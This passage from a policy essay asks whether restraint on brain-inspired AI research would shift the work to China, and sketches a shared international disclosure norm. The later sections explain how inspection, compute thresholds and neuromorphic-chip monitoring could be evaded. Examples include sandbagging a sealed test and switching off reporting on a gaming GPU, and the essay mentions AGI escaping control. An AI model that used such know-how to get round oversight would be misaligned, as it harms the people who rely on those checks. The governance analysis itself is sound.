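The cases differ on several points that affect how easily work can continue somewhere else. Brain-inspired AI is in the last row for comparison.

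| Research | Cost of equipment | Need for rare skills | How visible the work is | Commercial demand | Did a rival state already want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryonic stem cells | Moderate | High at first, in a few laboratories | High, since papers name their cell lines | Moderate, for future treatments | Several countries did, including China |
| Primate neuroscience | High, with animals and imaging | High | High | Moderate, for drugs and brain implants | Yes, China |
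| Gain-of-function virology | High, with containment laboratories | High | Moderate | Low | China had its own work |
| Nuclear fission, 1939–42 | Low for early experiments, enormous for a bomb | Very high | Low once papers stopped | Low | Germany from 1939, the Soviet Union by 1942 |
| Brain-inspired AI | Low for toy models, high for brain maps | High | Low for toy models, higher for brain maps | High | Yes, China |

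Commercial or medical demand seems to have mattered most for whether the work continued at home. Donors and states wanted stem cell treatments and replaced the federal money within a few years. Hardly anyone else wanted to fund research that made bird flu more contagious, so virologists waited for the government to reverse its decision. By that standard, restraint on brain-inspired AI research would quickly shift the work, mostly to Western companies.

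Work moved abroad more slowly because few people had the skills to do it. China had permissive stem cell laws and plenty of interest in the research, but the countries that gained most were those whose scientists already worked in the field. The move from Tübingen to Shanghai depended on one senior researcher, Logothetis, and the colleagues who went with him. A shortage of skills could also slow a large brain-inspired AI programme that China had to staff from nothing, but it offers less protection if Byrnes is right that a small team could make the discovery, because a single move like Logothetis's could be enough.

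A shift of brain-inspired AI research to China could be harder to notice than a shift in stem cell or primate research. Owen-Smith and McCormick could follow the stem cell field because papers have to name the cell lines they use, and anyone can see that a primate centre has closed. If a Chinese laboratory took over an abandoned project on learning rules, the first sign might be a paper with an unremarkable title, or there might be no sign.

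None of the four cases combines all the features of brain-inspired AI. Early fission experiments were cheap and rival states soon wanted the results, but no investors were offering hundreds of millions of dollars. Stem cell research had private money and foreign competitors, but nobody thought the first country to succeed might dominate the others. People objected to the stem cell and primate research because they thought destroying embryos and making animals suffer were wrong in themselves. A rival who didn't share the objection had nothing to fear from continuing. If brain-like AGI is as dangerous as Byrnes thinks, a rival that believes the warning has as much reason to stop as anyone.

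Four cases are too few to estimate how much work moves on average, and they are not a random sample. They are well known partly because people fought over them. If a funder quietly turned down a dangerous proposal and nobody ever did the work, historians would have little to find. The lack of such cases probably makes restraint look less effective than it is. But a foreign programme that secretly took over abandoned work would also be missing from the record, and that would make restraint look more effective than it is.

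The best statistics also fit this question poorly, because they measure total output and Byrnes is worried about a single discovery. Furman and colleagues could show that American stem cell research returned to its expected level by 2007 because they counted thousands of ordinary papers. A three-year dip in papers might delay a particular discovery by three years, or not at all if the person who would make it kept a grant.

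## Shared international norms for brain-inspired AI research

If Western and Chinese researchers held back the same results, neither side would gain by taking over what the other had dropped. A shared norm is a rule that scientists and funders in several countries expect one another to follow, and a few dozen people could start one without a treaty. It could be much narrower than a general refusal to fund research on cortical learning. Nobody appears to have worked out such a norm for brain-inspired AI, and there is little point in doing so unless China might take part.

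### Would China take part?

The most quoted evidence is encouraging but weak. In the 2020 survey by Hannas and colleagues, about 47 of the 49 Chinese researchers who answered (96 per cent) agreed that the safety of next-generation AI would require international structures and agreements. The sample probably favoured scientists with foreign ties, and agreeing required no sacrifice, since respondents weren't asked whether they would delay a paper of their own.

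Their other answers are harder to interpret. Among the specialists in brain-inspired AI, 83 per cent thought it would someday lead to AGI, compared with 64 per cent of the generalists. Yet a third of the specialists said there was no concern about AI safety in China, compared with 12 per cent of the generalists. Hannas and colleagues conclude that the specialists worry less. But the question was about the general level of concern in China, so a specialist who was worried but thought others weren't would have given the same answer.

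The CSET team was less confident about China's political leaders, mainly because scientific arguments are rarely among their top priorities. It suggested finding Chinese scientists who share the concern and can get officials to listen.

Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation is an obvious candidate for discussions of shared norms. He works on brain-inspired AI and joined a national expert committee on AI governance in 2019. Huang Tiejun of Peking University, whose interests include neuromorphic computing and AGI, sat on the same committee. So some of the people China consults about governing AI would immediately understand why a cortical learning rule might be dangerous, but they would also be judging their own field.

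In February 2026 Zeng told a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, that it was better to "slow down a bit" on superintelligence than to rush into something irreversible. He called for an effective international institution to coordinate AI safety and said countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) reprinted excerpts, with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's own. The Party's press is evidently willing to print arguments for slowing down, though that is far from adopting them as policy.

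Zeng's warning applies only to superintelligence, which he describes in the interview as something like a living being that people would struggle to control. He describes AGI as an information-processing tool with broad uses. If Byrnes is right that superintelligence would follow soon after the first impressive brain-like system, a norm that didn't cover AGI would take effect too late.

With Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, Zeng also led the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The conference is based in Beijing, and contributors to the paper included Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, China Mobile and the Shanghai AI Lab. The paper proposes a system centred on the United Nations, in which countries would monitor AI technology together, developers would disclose what their most advanced models can do, and experts would regularly publish joint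 tests. It borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines inspections with technical help, and from the World Health Organization's rules on reporting outbreaks.

Disclosing what advanced models can do would be useful for language models, but for brain-inspired AI the disclosure would probably come after the discovery that worries Byrnes. The same document criticizes export controls and "zero-sum" thinking, so Chinese negotiators might well want concessions on chips in return for cooperating.

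The United States and China have begun to discuss AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should always stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

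This seems unlikely to lead to limits on research. Chinese officials would have to agree to delay the brain-inspired general intelligence system that their current Five-Year Plan aims to build. Military scientists are involved in Beijing's main brain institute, and they are the people least likely to report a discovery to a foreign panel.

Mistrust already limits cooperation on much less sensitive research. When China launched an international consortium to map primate brains, nine institutions from seven countries joined, but political tensions deterred American ones, as Science reported. American scientists signed up as individuals instead, among more than 100 participants from 25 countries. A norm on brain-inspired AI could probably achieve something similar at first, with many Chinese brain researchers joining talks and perhaps a voluntary code. Neither government has yet accepted a rule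 on AI research that would let the other verify its compliance.

### What existing agreements cover

International agreements on brain technology already exist, and China has taken part in some of them. They mostly aim to protect people from devices and from misuse of their data.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* (2019) comes closest to covering brain-inspired AI, though apparently by accident. Its definition of neurotechnology includes procedures that "emulate" the structure and function of people's neural systems, which, read literally, includes a computer model of a person's cortex. But its stated purpose is innovation for health, and most of its nine principles concern patient safety, access and privacy. One recommends an international culture of open science, with shared facilities for data, which weighs against withholding research.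 Under another, which could be a basis for a new norm, researchers and companies should anticipate harmful uses before they deploy a technology. China isn't a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but non-members may sign up to the recommendation.

The 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, include China. In November 2025 they adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which UN News (2025) describes as non-binding guidance. It covers brain implants and headbands, the data they collect, and other data that reveal mental states, such as eye movements. For example, it calls for governments to forbid employers from collecting workers' neural data without consent. A brochure from UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions encourages more investment in neurotechnology for health and doesn't mention learning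 algorithms. The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, so the agency is a poor place for Washington and Beijing to reach agreements.

Voluntary rules sometimes turn into law. *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, a law firm's commentary in Inside Privacy, says UNESCO's earlier recommendation on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act.

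An ethics body under the Chinese Communist Party's science commission issued voluntary guidelines for brain-computer interfaces in February 2024. The text, which CSET translated as *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024), sorts devices by how far they intrude into the body, separates treatment from enhancement of healthy people, and recommends moderation, especially with enhancement. China has also had trial rules for ethics reviews of science in general since 2023. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) lists the science committee of the Central Military Commission among the bodies that issued them. Military researchers therefore can't dismiss ethics review as purely civilian, but this doesn't show how strictly anyone reviews their work.

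The International Brain Initiative connects the large national brain projects, including the American and Chinese ones. It has no power to make rules, but its members already know one another. Its *Major Activities of IBI* lists China as the leader of the working group on brain mapping and Europe as the leader of the one on neuroethics. The initiative's *Neuroethics Working Group* page lists a member from China, and topics such as fair access, bias and a framework for brain data that would be compatible with every country's project. In January 2026, a US neuroethics group discussed similar concerns, including privacy, consent and bias in AI models trained on brain data, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Multi-Council Working Group (MCWG) Meeting*.

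| Agreement or body | Main subject | Legal force | Are learning algorithms covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation, 2019 | Neurotechnology for health | Voluntary | Not by name, though "emulate" might include some |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2025 | Devices, neural data, consent | Voluntary | Not in the national commissions' brochure |
| China's interface guidelines, 2024 | Brain-computer interfaces | Voluntary | No, they are about interfaces |
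| International Brain Initiative | Cooperation between brain projects | None | Not among its working groups' listed topics |

A norm on cortical learning would therefore have almost nothing to build on. The people who run these bodies have spent years on privacy and consent, and they may consider a paper about synapses outside their remit.

### What scientists have agreed before

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for instance, that someone might put genes from tumour viruses into common bacteria. The following February about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier, and to keep postponing the most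 dangerous ones. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the moratorium during its seven months. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made the precautions a condition of its grants.

Berg's group had several advantages. It named particular experiments and asked for a delay of months, and an escaped microbe would have infected the scientists and their staff first. Laboratories could also contain the danger with sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria, whereas nobody can contain a learning rule once it is online.

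Soviet scientists attended the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA while their government was secretly building a biological weapons programme that went on to use genetic engineering. The organisers had left weapons off the agenda, which probably made it easier to agree, but the agreement did nothing to restrain the Soviet military. A norm among neuroscientists could likewise fail to restrain military research on brain-inspired AI.

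The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are better evidence about China. Chinese diplomats had argued since the mid-2010s for a code of conduct for biologists under the treaty that bans biological weapons. Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, then worked with scientists from about 20 countries and finished ten guidelines in 2021. Under the guidelines, scientists should consider misuse throughout their research and weigh benefits against harm when they publish. Chinese and American institutions reached agreement during a bad period in relations between their governments, and they did so by keeping the guidelines general. The guidelines don't list any forbidden experiments, and nobody checks whether scientists follow them.

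The warning about mirror life was far more specific. Its 38 authors named one thing that nobody should make, and published a technical report of about 300 pages so that others could check their reasoning. They included Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, who had worked on the biosecurity guidelines, and Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her own project to build a mirror cell. It's hard to dismiss a warning from people who are abandoning their own work. Nobody of similar standing in the science of cortical learning has given up their research and issued a similar warning.

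A 300-page report on cortical learning would also be risky to write. Persuading sceptics would require explaining which discoveries would be most powerful and how close they were, and many readers would want to make those discoveries.

### A possible design

The parts of a workable norm exist in scattered proposals and precedents. The table separates those from details invented for illustration.

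| Part of the norm | Existing proposal or precedent | Invented detail |
|---|---|---|
| Which results count | Mineault and colleagues prefer work that helps safety without adding much capability | Three tests of what a learning rule can do |
| Who judges | Breit's wartime committee screened papers on fission | Nine experts, three from China |
| Graded disclosure | Asilomar matched precautions to risk | Three grades, from full publication to a sealed deposit |
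| Matching conditions | Several American funders refuse to support mirror organisms | The same clause in Western and Chinese grants |
| Contact channel | The US announced one with China for AI incidents | A second one between national brain projects |
| Trigger for stronger steps | Hannas and colleagues want monitoring that detects "danger points" | A repeated result that holds up at larger scale |

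The hardest part is defining which research the norm covers. Mineault and colleagues borrow three levels of description from the vision scientist David Marr that help narrow the definition. Researchers can study what problem the brain solves, what procedure it uses, or how cells carry out that procedure. The norm could cover only procedures for learning. Most brain maps, recordings and medical research would then fall outside it, as would most work on the innate drives that Byrnes wants scientists to study.

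Many harmless papers describe how a synapse changes, so the norm would also need to test what a learning rule can do. For example, the norm could cover a result only if the rule comes at least partly from evidence about brains, one version of it learns three very different kinds of task without adjustment, and it needs no more than a tenth of the computation that the best published method needs for the same score. These numbers are arbitrary. The test would catch a working demonstration but miss a set of modest papers that someone else could combine into such a demonstration. A company could also avoid the test by finding the same rule with AI agents and never mentioning the brain. If the norm dropped the condition about brains, it would cover every large efficiency gain at every AI company, and the companies would refuse to join.

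A panel of judges would itself become a danger if its members learned each discovery. To avoid this, the panel could send the laboratory a sealed set of tasks. The laboratory would train its system on them and return the scores and a record of the computing time, without revealing the rule it had discovered. A laboratory that wanted to publish could deliberately score badly. This would become clear once its paper came out, but by then the rule would be public.

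The panel would then assign one of three grades:

- **Open.** The laboratory publishes everything.
- **Partial.** It publishes the biological finding but holds back the software and settings for a year.
- **Closed.** It deposits a dated, sealed copy to protect its claim to priority, and the panel reviews the case every six months.

A laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing would still attract attention, as American nuclear physicists did when they stopped. Every paper on learning rules could wait 60 days before release to hide the few that are withheld, but this would annoy many researchers whose work is harmless.

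Funders would have to enforce the grades, as the NIH did after Asilomar. The US National Science Foundation and China's National Natural Science Foundation could put the same clause into their grants. It would take effect on the same day in both countries and lapse if either foundation withdrew it. Each foundation could read the other's grant conditions but couldn't see whether grantees obeyed them. Flourish doesn't depend on grants from either foundation. Its investors might accept publication delays, since they benefit from secrecy, but they would have no reason to let a panel that includes Chinese scientists test their algorithms.

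The contact channel could run through the International Brain Initiative, where the two countries' scientists already meet. A message would include only the fact that a closed result existed and how strong it was. Even that is useful to a rival, because it shows that the result is achievable. A more cautious version would inform only the panel's chair until a second laboratory reported a similar result.

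Stronger steps would follow if two independent groups obtained the same closed result and the rule kept its advantage in a system 100 times larger. Governments would then have two weeks to meet. They might agree to stop larger experiments or to put the remaining work under joint supervision. They could not count on settling this in two weeks without earlier discussion, so a trigger would be useful mostly because it made them plan in advance.

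### One result from start to finish

Suppose that a university group in Zurich works out the rule that determines which connections cells in the cortex strengthen. The group uses it to train a small network to recognise images, understand speech and find its way through a maze. In this invented example, the best published method needs 10¹⁹ operations to reach a given score on all three tasks, while the new rule needs 5 × 10¹⁷, a twentieth as many. On a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, training takes about eight minutes instead of nearly three hours.

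Under its grant, the group must contact the panel before posting a paper. It runs the sealed tasks and does about as well on them as on its own tasks. The panel votes six to three for a closed grade. The group deposits its paper, and the panel's chair sends a notice to contacts in Beijing, Brussels and Washington.

After the Zurich group makes its deposit, the outcome depends mostly on how close other groups are to the same discovery. If a group in Shanghai has nearly the same rule, it can make its own deposit without losing credit to Zurich, and both governments learn from the second deposit that the discovery is spreading. Without the norm, the two groups would probably race to post first. But if no Chinese group is close, Chinese officials learn from the notice that a Western group has succeeded, and they might put more money into the search.

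The norm can also fail without anyone in China doing anything. A doctoral student from the Zurich group might join a startup that never signed up. A reader might reconstruct the rule from the group's last four papers. None of them met the definition when they were published, and the panel can't withdraw them now.

Even if everyone complies, the delay lasts only until another group finds and publishes the rule. If that would take 18 months, the norm delays publication by at most 18 months. During that time, a laboratory that studies epilepsy might lack a finding that would have helped it. Under a partial grade, the laboratory would have had access to the biology, and the three dissenting judges might have had good reason to prefer that.

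### Why inspectors would find little

The Zurich experiment used one chip for eight minutes. An inspector in Beijing would have to pick out a similar experiment from millions of routine jobs run on ordinary computers.

Most plans for international control of AI avoid this problem by focusing on large data centres. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to monitor national rules, and an agreement under which only countries that comply could import advanced chips. The plan takes advantage of a concentrated industry. Many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear export control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Regulators would have to watch only five to ten AI developers.

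Belfield says the case would be much weaker if better algorithms sharply reduced the need for computing power, which Byrnes expects them to do. Inspectors would then have little to count, and countries would have less reason to join, because access to advanced chips is no reward for a country that can manage with a gaming GPU.

Rules based on training compute could miss brain-like AGI by a wide margin. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Byrnes guesses that training brain-like AGI would take around 2 × 10²² operations, which is 1/500 of the EU threshold and 1/5,000 of the former US one.

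Neuromorphic hardware makes operations even harder to count. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) explain in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that regulators rely on three assumptions that don't hold for neuromorphic systems. The first is that more operations mean more capability, but a spiking chip's pulses don't convert neatly into the operations that the law counts. The second is that regulators can examine a finished model's weights, the strengths of its connections, but some of these chips keep changing their weights during use. The third is that developers can list their training data, which is hard to do for a device that keeps learning from whatever its sensors pick up.

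Their main example is IBM's NorthPole chip. Running a language model with 3 billion parameters, it produced about 42 tokens per second per watt, roughly 73 times the 0.58 produced by an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip. But the test favored NorthPole, which handled 28 requests at once while the H100 handled one, and chips are usually more efficient when they process many requests together. NorthPole also only runs models trained on other hardware, so it doesn't show that anyone could train a dangerous system below a legal threshold. For Byrnes's argument, the low number of operations is the bigger problem, and it would arise even on ordinary chips.

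Kashif and colleagues suggest new measurements, including the energy a chip uses to produce each answer and the share of its connections that change over a given period. If 2,000 of a chip's million connections change, the share is 0.2 per cent, and a jump to 15 per cent would show that the device had started learning or that someone had tampered with it. They also want countries to coordinate their rules through bodies such as the OECD. These ideas would help with medical devices or cars whose makers cooperate. But a researcher running a new learning rule on a gaming GPU wouldn't be using a chip that reports these measurements, and could switch off the reporting if the chip did.

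Brain mapping and primate experiments are easier to see. Governments could check grant lists, job advertisements and purchases, and Hannas and colleagues recommend combining this kind of monitoring with agreements and even mutual inspections. Governments might learn that an institute had hired twenty specialists in cortical learning who had published nothing for two years, but they wouldn't learn what the specialists had found.

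### Whether a norm can work without inspection

Biologists complied with the Asilomar moratorium even though nobody inspected their laboratories. They thought the danger might be real, they knew their colleagues would find out if they published a forbidden experiment, and they wanted to keep control of the rules. The same motives might lead neuroscientists to follow shared norms, because they depend on one another for jobs, reviews and invitations.

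A Chinese case shows how far reputation can help enforce a research norm. In December 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted a summit on human gene editing with American and British academies. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos before scientists had resolved the safety questions. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had done so. The norm hadn't stopped him, but more than 100 Chinese scientists condemned him almost at once, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison the following year. They knew about his work because he wanted credit for it, whereas a group that wanted a strategic advantage from a learning rule would keep the rule secret.

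A single defector may also be enough to defeat the norm. If ten groups are capable of the discovery and each has a 90 per cent chance of following the norm, the chance that all ten do is only 35 per cent. The norm is therefore a poor way to prevent publication for ever, but it looks much better as a way to delay it. If the ten groups are equally likely to make the discovery in any year and eight of them would keep it closed, the average wait before someone publishes it is five times as long as if all ten would publish. One of the eight could still use the discovery secretly.

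Shared interest is a stronger motive than reputation, but only for people who think that brain-like AGI might escape everyone's control. A Chinese official who thinks so has a selfish reason to keep the method from spreading, including to startups and armed groups at home, while one who thinks the Party could control it has reason to get it first. Zeng's interview suggests that people in Beijing are considering the first view, but the Five-Year Plan fits the second at least as well. American officials are similarly divided. Talks between scientists could change some of those beliefs even if they never produced a list of restricted results.

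A norm could affect military laboratories and secretive companies even if they ignored it and nobody could prove that they had. These groups read the open literature, and most of what they read comes from academics who care about their reputations and so have a reason to comply. If the academics kept the most dangerous results closed, a secret programme would have to find them for itself.
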